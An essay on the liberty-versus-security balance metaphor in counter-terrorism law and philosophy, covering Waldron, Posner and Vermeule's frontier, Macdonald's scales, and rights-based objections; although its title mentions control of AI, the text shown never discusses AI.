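# Balancing liberty against security: who gives up liberty, who gains safety, and what follows for control of AI

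## What it means to balance liberty against security

To balance liberty against security is to treat them as goods that a government must weigh against each other, allowing people less freedom when a danger grows and more when it passes. The balance metaphor pictures the two as weights on a scale. Politicians, judges and scholars used it constantly after al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. Many governments then gave their police and intelligence services wider powers to watch, search and detain people, and often defended those powers by saying that the old balance no longer suited the new danger.

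In the United States, the best-known official wording comes from *What to Do* (2004), a chapter of recommendations in the 9/11 Commission's report. The commissioners observed that the Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks, had given investigators large new powers, and that many of their own proposals would further increase the government's presence in people's lives. They therefore said Americans should stay alert to threats to civil liberties. "This balancing is no easy task," they wrote. A page later they called the choice between security and liberty "a false choice", arguing that nothing was more likely to endanger American liberties than another successful attack. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because balancing liberty against security seems to require a choice between them.

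British ministers used the same metaphor with fewer reservations. In May 2006 the prime minister, Tony Blair, called for "a profound re-balancing of the civil liberties debate", according to JURIST's *Blair calls for ‘profound re-balancing’ of UK civil liberties debate* (2006). A month later, 4ni's *Blair wants criminal justice system 'rebalanced'* reported him as saying that the argument was about whose civil liberties "take priority", and that he wanted to shift the decision towards the law-abiding majority. His version of the metaphor is unusually frank because it involves two groups of people. That July the Home Office published a review of criminal justice with "rebalancing" in the title. Much of it dealt with ordinary crime. JURIST's *UK criminal justice review calls for tougher sentencing rules* (2006) lists proposals to end automatic sentence reductions for guilty pleas and to release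 prisoners only on a unanimous vote of the parole board. But the Home Office also named international terrorism among the new challenges, and judged the existing system too favourable to liberty.

Christopher Michaelsen's *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security* (2006) surveyed the debate that followed. Defenders of the new powers argued that civil liberties must not stop a government from responding to an emergency, citing President Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the American Civil War. Opponents replied that rights a government can revoke in a crisis are worth little, and pointed to the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Michaelsen found it most striking that the great majority of analysts on both sides agreed on the need for a balance, though they differed over where it should lie.

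Even people who reject the balance metaphor tend to fall back on it. Benjamin Wittes, who writes on law and security, gives Barack Obama as an example in *Against a Crude Balance* (Brookings, September 2011). In his 2009 inaugural address, Obama rejected the choice between safety and ideals as false. Four months later, at the National Archives, he described a spectrum with advocates of transparency at one end and advocates of "anything goes" at the other, and placed the sensible American public somewhere between them.

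### Franklin and the Penn family's taxes

Critics of security laws often quote Benjamin Franklin's statement that people who surrender "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. They now use it to warn against trading personal freedom for the protection of a powerful state, which was not what Franklin was writing about.

Wittes traced the words to a letter of 1755, which Franklin is presumed to have written for the Pennsylvania Assembly during the French and Indian War. The Assembly needed money to defend the frontier and wanted to tax land, including the estates of the Penn family, who ruled the colony from afar. The governor, who owed his post to the family, kept vetoing the Assembly's bills on their behalf. He then accused the Assembly of holding up the colony's defence by insisting on a tax it knew he would veto. The family later offered cash for the frontier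 if the Assembly admitted it had no power to tax their lands, so Franklin probably meant the word "purchase" literally.

The essential liberty in the letter was a legislature's right to govern, and in particular to raise taxes for the common defence. Franklin wanted the Assembly to protect the frontier, so in his view exercising this liberty would also provide security. People who quote him against wiretapping may be right about wiretapping, but they cannot claim his authority for their position. The usual reading also leaves out the subject of the quarrel, which was who should pay for everyone's safety and on whose terms.

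### Liberty, civil liberties and security

Franklin was writing about the liberty of an assembly, while the liberty at issue after 2001 was mostly that of individuals. Even in this narrower sense, the word is ambiguous. Conor Gearty, a scholar of human-rights law, notes in *Escaping Hobbes* that "liberty" can mean being left alone by all authority, which philosophers call negative liberty, or taking an active part in governing, which is closer to what they call positive liberty. He thinks the vagueness does harm because it lets people in power act as they like in the name of freedom. President George W. Bush devoted almost all of his second inaugural address to liberty while his administration was running the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, and he gave no sign of noticing any conflict.

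Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher and the best-known critic of the balance metaphor, distinguishes liberty in general from particular liberties in *Safety and security*, a chapter published in 2012. Liberty in general is the absence of restraint on what a person may do, and nearly every law reduces it a little. A one-way street, for example, reduces it for drivers. A particular liberty is the freedom to do a specified thing, such as publishing a newspaper or leaving the country. Civil liberties are the freedoms of the person that the law singles out for protection, among them freedom from detention without trial, from arbitrary search and from censorship. Gearty notes that Waldron found at least four meanings of the term "civil liberties", and that British lawyers long took it to concern mainly the control of police powers.

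The distinction affects how we weigh liberty against security. An airport rule that makes passengers take off their shoes restricts liberty in the general sense. A law that lets ministers imprison a suspect indefinitely without trial takes away a civil liberty. Someone who treats both simply as "liberty" assumes that they differ only in degree, which may well be the point in dispute.

Philosophers have given security much less attention than liberty, and Waldron complains that people who talk of trading one for the other almost never ask what security means. On his first working definition, a person is more secure against terrorist attack when they become less likely to be killed or injured in one, and a population is more secure when this holds for many of its members. Waldron calls this the pure safety conception and considers it too thin, but it is roughly what most people mean when they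 speak of the balance. It differs from national security, which concerns the integrity and power of the state as an institution. A stronger state may or may not make ordinary people safer.

### Waldron's article

Later critics of the balance metaphor keep returning to Waldron's "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance", published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2003. Macdonald's *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009), a review of the dispute, cites it for several objections. Balancing assumes that a rise in danger justifies a matching cut in liberty, whereas rights are supposed to resist that kind of calculation. Talk of a single balance hides who loses liberty and who gains security. Weaker civil liberties can leave people less secure against their own state. And defenders of balancing who reply that potential victims have rights too raise a problem of conflicting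 rights, which weighing is poorly suited to settle.

Waldron (2010) later wrote in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, the collection that reprints the article, that talk of balancing has a "treacherous logic". People accept it in easy cases, such as the shoes at the airport, and others then use it to justify mass detention and abusive interrogation. He allowed that a very great increase in danger may warrant rethinking some rights, but not others, such as the right not to be tortured.

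### A pair of scales and a trade-off

Lucia Zedner (2005), in *Securing liberty in the face of terror*, judged the metaphor of balance dangerous but so pervasive that scholars had to ask what lies in the scales, what tips them and in whose interest. The word "balance" can refer to two pictures that work differently, so it helps to establish first which one a speaker has in mind.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, states the metaphor most clearly in his book *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006). Posner held that the September 11 attacks had changed the relative weights of security and liberty, and that the scope of constitutional rights should change in response. For each right he looked for a "point of balance", where widening the right slightly would reduce public safety more than it increased personal liberty, and narrowing it slightly would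 reduce liberty more than it increased safety.

Each extra day that police may hold a suspect without charge gives investigators more time, which may make the public safer, but it also reduces the suspect's liberty. Under Posner's rule, the limit should rise only as long as the next day adds more in safety than it takes away in liberty. If *x* is the scope of the right, *L*(*x*) the value of the liberty it gives and *S*(*x*) the value of the public safety that remains, the balance is the *x* that maximizes *L*(*x*) + *S*(*x*). After an attack, people value safety more, so the maximum shifts towards a narrower right and the number of permitted days goes up.

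Posner illustrated his rule with a pair of scales, one pan for liberty and one for security. Macdonald points out that the illustration does not fit the rule. The rule concerns a trade-off, in which gaining some of one good means giving up some of the other, but anyone can add weight to one pan without removing any from the other.

Macdonald shows the difference with an invented example. Before the attacks, one pan holds twelve units of liberty and the other twelve units of security. Each unit gives people one unit of welfare, so the pans are level. After the attacks, people attach more importance to security. Macdonald represents this by halving the welfare from each unit of security, reasoning that people now need more security to reach the same level of welfare. The security pan now weighs six and the liberty pan still weighs twelve, so the scales tip towards liberty. Macdonald gives three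 ways to level them again.

| | Units of security | Units of liberty | Weight of security pan | Weight of liberty pan | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the attacks | 12 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Trade four units of liberty for four of security | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Add twelve units of security | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Add sixteen units of security and two of liberty | 28 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 28 |

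Only one of the three ways to restore the balance gives up any liberty. So a government that has shown that liberty and security are out of balance has not yet shown that anyone must lose a freedom. It might inspect more cargo or guard chemical plants better without changing anyone's rights.

The trade of four units levels Posner's scales, but it is a bad trade by his own rule because it lowers total welfare from eighteen to sixteen. Each unit of liberty that people give up was worth one, and each unit of security they receive is worth a half.

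Some of this comes from the odd device of halving, and a defender of Posner could fairly object that people who care more about security would value each unit of it more. Suppose instead that a unit of security doubles in worth. The security pan then weighs twenty-four against twelve, so levelling the scales would take more liberty or less security. Posner's rule would recommend the reverse, since giving up four units of liberty would gain security worth eight. In either calculation, the level of the pans is a poor guide to what his rule requires.

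Macdonald then tested the scales on all nine combinations of liberty and security rising, falling or staying the same. He measured the imbalance as the difference between the two pans' shares of the total weight. The results are sometimes absurd. Suppose a unit of liberty weighs twice as much as a unit of security, and people start with twelve units of each, so that the pans weigh twelve and six and the imbalance is one third. If a measure cuts liberty to six units and security to eight, the pans weigh six and four and the imbalance shrinks to one fifth, so the scales favour a measure that leaves people with less of both. If a measure instead raises liberty to twenty-one units and security to fourteen, the imbalance grows to one half, so the scales count against a measure that gives people more of both. In the hard case, where security rises and liberty falls, the scales can show that a measure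 overshoots, but not whether the gain is worth the loss.

Julian Sanchez, who writes about privacy and surveillance, reads the image differently in *The Trouble With “Balance” Metaphors* (2011). He thinks the obvious fault of the scales is that they suggest a zero-sum relation, in which one side rises only as the other falls. This disagreement is smaller than it seems. The pans of a real pair of scales move in opposite directions, but what is in one pan does not affect what is in the other. People who picture the pans moving can easily conclude that the contents trade off too. Sanchez suspects that this helps explain the appeal of "security theater", meaning measures that make a show of protection. If people picture privacy and security on a scale, a loss of privacy feels like a gain in security even when nobody is any safer.

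Sanchez's deeper complaint, which also applies to Posner's rule, is that talk of balance hides how rarely anyone has found a common measure for liberty and security. A scale can compare a toaster with a giraffe because it ignores everything about them except their weight. Adding *L* to *S* likewise assumes that someone has found a common measure for an hour in a police cell and a small reduction in the chance of a bombing.

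One of Sanchez's readers, Paul Harrison, defended the metaphor in a comment on the post. He took "balance" to mean choosing how heavily to weight each interest in a sum, which doesn't imply that the interests always conflict. Near the best available policy, he added, the choice will look zero-sum anyway, because small changes there gain about as much on one side as they lose on the other. This defends the metaphor better than the image of scales does, and it makes the dispute partly a factual one about whether a government still has unused ways to make people safer without reducing their freedom. While it does, it is premature to call a sacrifice necessary. Eric Posner, the judge's son, and Adrian Vermeule argue that advanced democracies rarely overlook such opportunities, and so usually stand at a "security–liberty frontier" where more of one means less of the other.

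## The case that liberty and security must be traded

The most careful defence of the view that liberty and security must be traded is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the American law professors Eric Posner of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard. They argued that a government should have wide latitude to adjust people's liberties in an emergency, wherever ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it, and that judges should not second-guess the result. They start from the trade-off thesis, which holds that once policy is efficient, more security requires less liberty and more liberty requires less security. Their advice about judges also depends on claims about how governments and courts behave, and most of the serious disagreement is about those claims.

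### The frontier

Each policy *p* that a government could adopt against terrorism, with the knowledge and money it has, gives the population some amount of security, *S*(*p*), and some amount of liberty, *L*(*p*). We can plot these on a graph with liberty on the horizontal axis and security on the vertical axis. A policy lies on the security–liberty frontier if no other available policy offers more of one good and at least as much of the other. A government below the frontier can increase one or both goods without reducing either, but once it reaches the frontier, any gain in one means a loss of the other.

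The government's task is to pick the point on the frontier with the greatest joint benefit. If *W*(*S*, *L*) is the welfare that people get from given amounts of security and liberty, the best policy is the *p* that maximizes *W*(*S*(*p*), *L*(*p*)). This is more flexible than Richard Posner's rule, because *W* only has to rank combinations of the two goods, not add them in a common unit. Eric Posner and Vermeule think people can judge how much extra security would make up for a given loss of liberty.

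Posner and Vermeule say that the frontier between liberty and security "conveys no information about where the optimal tradeoff point lies", since that depends on what people in the society value (quoted in Blackman, 2011, *The Social Cost Frontier*). A civil libertarian could accept the frontier and still ask for a point on it with a great deal of liberty and a fair amount of danger. Posner and Vermeule also grant that liberty and security sometimes support each other, since nobody can enjoy liberty without some security.

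Suppose a government has five policies to choose from, with the invented scores below.

| Policy | Liberty | Security | Welfare if people value both equally | Welfare if people value security double | Security under a new threat | Welfare under the new threat, both valued equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 7 | 12 |
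| D | 1 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

Policy E is wasteful, because B has more liberty and more security. The other four policies make up the frontier, and at the start B is the best of them. An attack can change that in two ways. People may value security more, and then C overtakes B by 23 to 22. Or their values may stay the same while the new threat makes the more open policies more dangerous, and then C beats B by 12 to 11. In both cases the government should move from B to C, giving up three units of liberty, and restore them when the danger passes.

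Real trade-offs between liberty and security are easy to find. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009), a critique of unchecked executive power, lists the ones that defenders of such power usually cite. Privacy laws may stop investigators from tracing a terrorist's money through bank records. A suspect who sees a lawyer may stop talking, and a public trial may force prosecutors to reveal a secret source.

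### Why courts should defer

*Accommodating emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) describes two views of what judges should do in an emergency. The "strict enforcement" view is that judges should apply the usual constitutional rules, though the emergency may change the outcome by giving the government stronger reasons for acting. The "accommodation" view is that judges should relax the rules and let power move from the legislature and the courts to the executive. Its supporters accept that an executive may misuse this power for political gain, but think the added security is worth the risk.

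Posner and Vermeule favour accommodation. The law blog Opinio Juris printed the core of their argument, in excerpts from their book, in its *Online Symposium* (2007). They argue that when an emergency strikes, a rational and well-functioning government will already be on the frontier, where more security requires less liberty, and will move along it as the threat changes. By "rational and well-functioning" they mean that the government makes no systematic errors of judgement, seeks the welfare of the whole polity, and is as willing to restore liberty afterwards as it was to restrict it. In their view, judges know less than the executive about the threat and about security, so there is no reason to expect them to pick a better point. Judges should therefore uphold any measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly every measure.

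The conclusion is comparative, which makes it harder to refute than it looks. Posner and Vermeule admit that governments blunder in emergencies, but they argue that a critic must show both that governments get some class of measures wrong on average and that judges would improve matters. Showing that presidents gain power in a crisis isn't enough either. Vermeule (2008) accepts that they usually do, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

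Still, the frontier alone doesn't determine what judges should do, since someone can believe in it and also want courts to check that the government has reached it. Mark Davies, who reviewed *Terror in the Balance* in 2007, accepted that officials who fight terrorism mean at least as well as any others, and concluded that judges should make sure their proposed actions are reasonable, as they do for any agency.

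### Vermeule's reply to his critics

Many critics attacked the frontier itself, but Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replied that their objections do not refute it. Some of them redefine the terms, treating liberty as part of security or security as part of liberty. For example, the human-rights lawyer Fionnuala Ní Aoláin argues in *Terror Conflated?* (2008) that security properly understood already includes rights. Others object that many actual policies lie below the frontier. Vermeule considers both points consistent with the thesis, and adds that nobody has offered an alternative framework that is both well specified and really different.

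He is right about redefinition as a matter of logic. If we count safety from wrongful arrest as part of security, a harsh detention law will score lower on security than before, and may turn out to be as wasteful as policy E. But the remaining policies still have a frontier, along which people must choose between liberty and security. The redefinition changes which policies look wasteful, and for someone deciding whether to pass the detention law, this could matter more than whether a frontier exists.

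He is also right that wasteful policies don't refute the thesis, since the definition allows for policies below the frontier. But this reply makes the thesis very hard to refute. If a government has a limited set of policies, and no single one is best for both liberty and security, some of them must form a frontier, whatever the evidence about terrorism. Vermeule himself, as Blackman reports, calls the graph an "expository device" and says it is not an empirical claim about security policy. A minister who wants to justify a particular loss of liberty therefore still has to show that policy has reached the frontier.

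### Gains that governments overlook

Posner and Vermeule cite political coalitions as evidence that advanced democracies are usually on the frontier, where more security requires less liberty. If a policy were bad for both, civil-liberties groups and pro-security groups should join forces against it, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is seldom seen in such a coalition.

Macdonald answers with cases from the years after 2001, drawing on Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon's book *The Next Attack* (2005). As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials inspected about five per cent of them. An American programme to inspect cargo in foreign ports had no workable plan for ports in poor countries, which Benjamin and Simon thought terrorists were most likely to use. The authorities had accepted applications from 5,000 companies but had checked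 only 597 of them. Loose nuclear material was a still clearer gap, and governments could guard it better without reducing anyone's civil liberties. Benjamin and Simon considered securing it the key to preventing nuclear terrorism, and thought the existing effort far too weak. John Mueller believes that terrorists are very unlikely ever to get a nuclear weapon, but he agreed that governments should control the material carefully.

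In *Foolish Deference*, Aziz Huq (2007), then a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, observed that Congress had still not acted on a list of the 9/11 Commission's proposals almost three years after the commission reported.

Posner and Vermeule could reply that inspections cost money and delay trade. For Vermeule, a larger security budget moves the frontier outwards, so a government with a fixed budget might be on its frontier even if most containers go unopened. This is a fair answer, but it makes the loss of liberty "necessary" only under a budget that the same government chose. A minister who calls detention unavoidable may mean that it is cheaper than hiring port inspectors. Macdonald complains that framing the issue as a balance excludes this question of how the money is spent.

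Governments also miss chances to restore liberty. After the September 11 attacks, Parliament let British ministers detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely without trial. This required suspending part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Convention permits only as far as an emergency strictly requires. In December 2004, eight of nine Law Lords, then Britain's highest judges, ruled against the suspension. The authorities were dealing with British suspects without locking them up indefinitely, so the judges could not see why foreign suspects had to be locked up. Ministers had chosen these other means themselves, which makes it hard to believe that the same means would have failed with foreigners, although the government had perhaps been too lenient with the British suspects.

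Posner and Vermeule ask why a government would ever restrict liberty without improving security, and the aftermath of this ruling suggests an answer. The prime minister and the home secretary both said they did not want to be accused, after an attack, of having done too little. A minister who thinks like this will keep a useless restriction, because voters may punish the minister for removing it and will hardly notice that it doesn't work.

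Loose rules can make people less safe. National security letters let the FBI demand records without a judge's order, and the bureau's requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004. In December 2003, after intelligence suggested a New Year's Eve attack on Las Vegas, agents used the letters to collect guest lists from casinos. Macdonald asks whether the FBI might have found better leads under a tighter rule. He offers no proof, but the Brandon Mayfield case supports his suspicion. The special court that handles intelligence surveillance let the FBI monitor Mayfield after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, and two weeks later the bureau admitted that it had no real evidence against him. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed a lack of rigour at the FBI. Davies uses the case to argue, on security grounds, for ordinary judicial review, and a more demanding judge could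 have protected Mayfield's privacy and saved the investigators time.

Posner and Vermeule's own work weakens their argument from the missing coalitions. They believe that civil libertarians can panic too, overestimating the threat to liberty and underestimating what a measure does for security. Their example is section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed courts to order businesses to hand over records in national-security investigations. Grand juries had long done much the same without a judge's oversight, so Posner and Vermeule thought the section might be better for the people under investigation. The ACLU nevertheless called it dangerous and unconstitutional. Macdonald infers that if the ACLU can oppose a measure that improves both liberty and security, the rarity of its alliances with pro-security groups is poor evidence that no such measures remain.

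These cases don't show that every restriction could have been avoided without losing security. But they make it unreasonable to presume that a government is on the frontier, a presumption that was supposed to make checking unnecessary. A blog post on Vermeule's paper, *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), points out that it is hard to tell whether a policy is on the frontier, the only place where the trade makes sense. The curve may also be far from smooth. Starting warrantless surveillance of citizens, for instance, might bring a modest gain in security and a drastic loss of liberty.

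### Fear and judgement in an emergency

Posner and Vermeule's well-functioning government makes no systematic errors, but critics argue that officials in a panic overestimate the benefits of security measures and underestimate the loss of liberty, or give in to voters who do. If so, governments will tend to restrict liberty too much in emergencies.

Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, answer that fear can also alert people to real dangers. Airline security before September 2001 assumed that hijackers could not fly an aircraft and did not want to die. The attacks exposed both mistakes and showed that better security could save thousands of lives, rather than the hundreds people had assumed. Someone who then supported stricter measures may just have been updating their estimate with better information. Posner and Vermeule also argue that emergencies break up bad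 arrangements. They credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, the Great Depression with social security, and the Second World War with bringing women into the workforce. They doubt that anyone can shield judges from panic without unacceptable drawbacks.

The point about information is good, but the historical examples are weaker. Emancipation began as a president's war measure, but social security went through Congress, and none of the listed reforms depended on keeping judges from reviewing a particular detainee's case. The examples show that good things can come out of a crisis, which few critics would deny.

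In a passage that Holmes quotes from *Less Safe, Less Free*, the constitutional lawyers David Cole and Jules Lobel see "deep-rooted reasons" why officials in a crisis are unlikely to balance security and the rule of law fairly or accurately. The British ministers' fear of blame looks like one such reason, and it doesn't require anybody to panic. Another, according to Ní Aoláin, is that an emergency is a rare chance to legislate, so officials who have long wanted a power bring out their old arguments for it. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 within days of an attack, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of one. Posner and Vermeule accept that politicians exploit such openings, but see no reason to think that they do so from worse motives than usual. The motives may not matter, though, because if most of the people with proposals ready want more power for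 the police, the resulting laws will lean that way even if everyone is sincere.

Huq objects that an executive may have experts and secret information and still not use them well. He cites the invasion of Iraq, which drew resources away from the region where Osama bin Laden was hiding, and says that the Bush administration used its speed and control of information to push through policies it had wanted before the attacks. He also rejects the idea that judges must stay ignorant of security matters. When the Canadian Supreme Court struck down a system of indefinite detention, it described how courts could gain experience with such matters or call on expert advisers. Huq's evidence about the executive comes mostly from one administration, and Posner and Vermeule claim only that governments do no worse in emergencies than at other times. But their case for deference depends on a stronger claim,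 that an executive left alone will usually do at least as well as one that has to explain itself to a court, and Huq's evidence weakens that claim.

Holmes suggests that rules written beforehand can protect against panic even if nobody is immune to it. When his daughter lay in a coma, two nurses came in to give her blood. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They followed this script despite being in a hurry, because people in a hurry make mistakes. Posner and Vermeule warn that "procedural excess can be disastrous" when time is short, and nurses, unlike presidents, face the same emergency repeatedly. Holmes replies that terrorism is often new but not urgent in this sense. A threat that lasts for decades leaves time for a second opinion, such as a hearing on whether the government should keep holding a prisoner.

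This suggests that deference should vary with the circumstances. Ní Aoláin accepts some deference close to the crisis but wants scrutiny to increase as the crisis recedes. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes that courts stop deferring when there is reason to believe that officials have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. In 2025 President Trump relied on a law that applies only during an invasion, during a rebellion or when regular forces cannot enforce the law. A federal appeals court held that his assessment of the last condition deserved a high degree of deference. An article in The Dispatch objected that comparing the facts with the words of a statute is ordinary work for a judge.

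None of these critics shows that liberty and security never conflict, and several say outright that they do. Holmes dislikes the language of trade-offs but thinks that it "makes some sense in some contexts", and Ní Aoláin agrees that neither interest is absolute. If a defendant can get a fair trial only by learning an informant's name, and the informant may die as a result, inspecting more containers will not help either of them. Vermeule is right that everyone should accept this. People can do so without believing that their government is on the frontier or that judges should not intervene.

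### One total for a whole society

So far, *S* and *L* have been amounts that belong to a society. In Posner and Vermeule's model, the government maximizes the welfare of the whole polity, and each policy gets one score for security and one for liberty. Blackman, who is sympathetic to the model, relabels the axes "individual liberty" and "collective safety", but still plots each policy as a single point. Finding that point requires adding up the policy's effects on many people.

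A hypothetical town has a hundred residents, each with ten units of liberty. Under one policy, the police search everybody who enters a public building, and each resident loses one unit of liberty and gains 1.8 units of security. Under another, the police detain ten residents without trial. Those ten lose all their liberty and become no safer, while the other ninety lose no liberty and gain two units of security each. Under either policy, the town as a whole loses 100 units of liberty and gains 180 units of security.

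The two policies are the same point on the graph. *W* depends only on the totals, so it must rank them equally, whatever the townspeople value. An economist could fix this by recording each resident's liberty and security separately, but the model would then have two hundred quantities instead of two, and "more liberty" would no longer have a single meaning. Posner and Vermeule discuss the danger that majorities will exploit minorities, and in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006) they deny that it is greater in emergencies. But they treat it as a possible malfunction of government, and the two policies would differ just as much if the government were working perfectly. Waldron's objection to totals starts from that difference between the policies.

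## Giving up one's own liberty and giving up other people's

Searching everyone in the town and detaining ten residents burden people very differently, even though the totals match. Waldron explains the difference by asking whether the people who lose liberty are the ones who become safer. The trade-off is intra-personal if they are, and inter-personal if some people lose liberty so that others become safer. The distributive critique is the objection that talk of a single balance hides this difference.

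### Waldron's cases

Waldron starts with seat belt laws. A driver who has to wear a seat belt is less free to sit in the car as they like, but less likely to die in a crash. If everyone obeys the law, everyone is a little less free and a little safer. Waldron compares this to a shopper buying more potatoes and less meat when the price of meat goes up. The shopper may choose badly, but the choice doesn't leave anyone else with less meat.

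The airport search is slightly more complicated, because most passengers are no danger to anyone. They put up with the search because one of them might be dangerous and nobody knows which. Still, the passengers who give up some liberty by being searched also get a safer flight.

In the last case, a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss, and the men have to leave the plane. The men lose some liberty and gain no safety, while the other passengers may be safer, or may only feel safer. Waldron calls this "a game of majorities and minorities". He had used the example in 2007 in The New York Review of Books, citing a newspaper report from the year before about six Muslims.

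Waldron's 2003 article makes the difference more exact by defining how one person's liberty affects another's security. It measures a person's insecurity by the risk *R* that they face, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the risk to A rises from *Rm* to *Rn* when B's liberty increases from *Lx* to *Ly*, B's extra liberty reduces A's security by *Rn* − *Rm*. In the airport queue, every passenger is both A and B, so the passengers can sensibly ask how much of their own liberty they would give up to be safer. On the plane, the Muslim men are B and everyone else is A. If the other passengers say "we must give up some liberty", they are talking about the Muslim men's liberty.

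### The argument in steps

David Cole made a similar complaint in Boston Review in 2002, writing that despite all the talk of sacrificing liberty, the American government had at first sacrificed mainly the liberties of noncitizens. Waldron, who credits Cole with seeing this very early, connects it to a general view about rights.

1. A measure takes an important liberty from a limited group of people.
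2. Most of the resulting safety goes to people outside the group.
3. The members of the group have a right to that liberty, and the purpose of such rights is to limit what one person must bear for the sake of others.
4. Therefore, showing that society as a whole gains more than it loses does not answer the group's complaint.

Whether a measure fits the first two premises is a question of fact, and many measures won't fit them. The third premise is a moral claim that philosophers disagree about.

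The conclusion rules out only one defence of a measure. A government might still defend detention by showing that the people it has locked up are dangerous. A bomber in prison has lost liberty for other people's safety, but he can hardly complain that he did nothing to deserve it. The argument is about innocent people, and any system for detaining suspects will detain some of them.

### A city of a million people

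A hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people can choose between two measures against terrorism. Measure A makes everyone queue for searches, which takes each resident 8.76 hours a year, or about ten minutes a week. Under measure B, the police detain 1,000 people for a year because those people belong to a group that may include a few attackers. Nearly all of the 1,000 are innocent. Each measure prevents five expected deaths, and everybody in the city faces the same risk from an attack.

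| | Measure A: searches | Measure B: detention |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose liberty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours that each of them loses | 8.76 | 8,760 |
| Total hours lost | 8,760,000 | 8,760,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented | 5 | 5 |
| Fall in each loser's own risk of death | 1 in 200,000 | at most 1 in 200,000 |
| Share of the safety that goes to people who lose no liberty | none | at least 99.9% |

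Someone who looks only at the totals has no reason to prefer either measure, but the residents do. A person with forty years left has about 350,000 hours to live, so lowering their risk of death by 1 in 200,000 gives them about 1.75 hours of expected life. Under measure A, they spend nearly nine hours in queues for this. They might think that too much, or they might think an hour in a queue is far better than an hour dead. Either way, they are comparing a loss and a gain in their own life. Under measure B, a person in detention gives up 8,760 hours for at most the same 1.75, which could not be worthwhile for them however they valued an hour.

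Someone who judges measures by total harm will object that hours are the wrong unit. A person detained for a year may lose their job, home or marriage, so the year does more than a thousand times the harm of 8.76 hours in queues. That is surely right, and it gives them a reason to prefer measure A. But we can adjust the numbers. If a year in detention is ten times as bad as the same number of hours in queues, detaining 100 people does as much total harm as searching everyone, and each of the 100 has the same complaint that the 1,000 had.

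### Separate persons

Waldron relies mainly on two philosophers, Robert Nozick and John Rawls. In 1974 Nozick asked why a society may not impose a burden on some people for a greater benefit to others, when a person will go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, or save money for old age. He answered that society is not a person who makes a sacrifice and later enjoys the benefit. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," he wrote, in a passage that Waldron quotes. Making one of them suffer for the others benefits only the others.

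Nozick and Rawls disagreed about much, including whether the state should redistribute wealth, but both accepted the separateness of persons, the principle that a gain to one person does not make good a loss to another, since each has only one life. Rawls thought that people who add up gains and losses across a population fail to take seriously "the plurality and distinctness of individuals". He had already written in a 1958 article that a departure from equal liberty always needs a justification. In the city, the 999,000 people outside detention each gain a little safety, but that safety does not give a year back to anyone inside.

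Waldron was surprised that legal scholars wrote about counter-terrorism as though nobody had ever made this point. His example is a passage in which Posner and Vermeule discuss maximizing the aggregate.

The principle shows that the prisoner gets no compensation, but not, as its supporters sometimes suggest, that a government may never impose a loss without compensating for it. Nozick also objected to using one person for the benefit of others, but this objection fits some measures better than others. An interrogator who beats a suspect for information is plainly using the suspect. A police force that detains people in case they are dangerous is trying to remove a threat, and it gains nothing from holding them if they turn out to be harmless. It has still imposed a heavy loss on them for other people's sake, but Waldron needs a claim about rights to show that this wrongs them.

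### Rights as trumps

In *Taking Rights Seriously*, an essay that The New York Review of Books published in December 1970, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a government needs more than a net benefit to justify restricting a right. A net benefit is enough for ordinary restrictions. New York City may stop motorists from driving up Lexington Avenue if officials believe, on sound evidence, that the gain to the many outweighs the inconvenience to the few, because motorists have no right to drive there. But people do have a right to free speech against the government, so the same justification is not enough to restrict their speech. If it were, the right would add nothing, since a government should have some such reason for any restriction.

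Dworkin later compared rights to trumps in a card game. A low trump beats the highest card of an ordinary suit, and in politics a right defeats an appeal to the general benefit even when the benefit is real. The comparison can mislead, because Dworkin allowed that a government may override a right to protect the rights of others or to prevent a catastrophe.

He based rights on the ideas that some ways of treating a person are inconsistent with that person's dignity, and that a government owes weaker members of a community the same concern and respect that powerful members have secured for themselves. If so, making a right too narrow is worse than making it too wide, because the first insults the person whose right it is, while the second loses some efficiency. Criminal courts already work on this basis, since most people think it better to let many guilty defendants go free than to punish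 one innocent person. In Richard Posner's "point of balance", by contrast, a unit of lost safety and a unit of lost liberty are equally regrettable once each has its proper weight.

Two professors, Paul Dietl and James McClellan, objected that Dworkin had confused basic rights with absolute ones. They said that we limit speech for good reasons and that weighty enough considerations of utility can limit any right. Dworkin replied that "weighty" can mean two things (Dietl, McClellan and Dworkin 1971). A benefit may be weighty only because a vast number of people each get a little of it, or because it matters a great deal to each person who receives it, however few they are. He thought that only the second kind could compete with a right. Measure B offers almost everyone in the city a benefit of the first kind, which is very small and looks large only when multiplied by a million.

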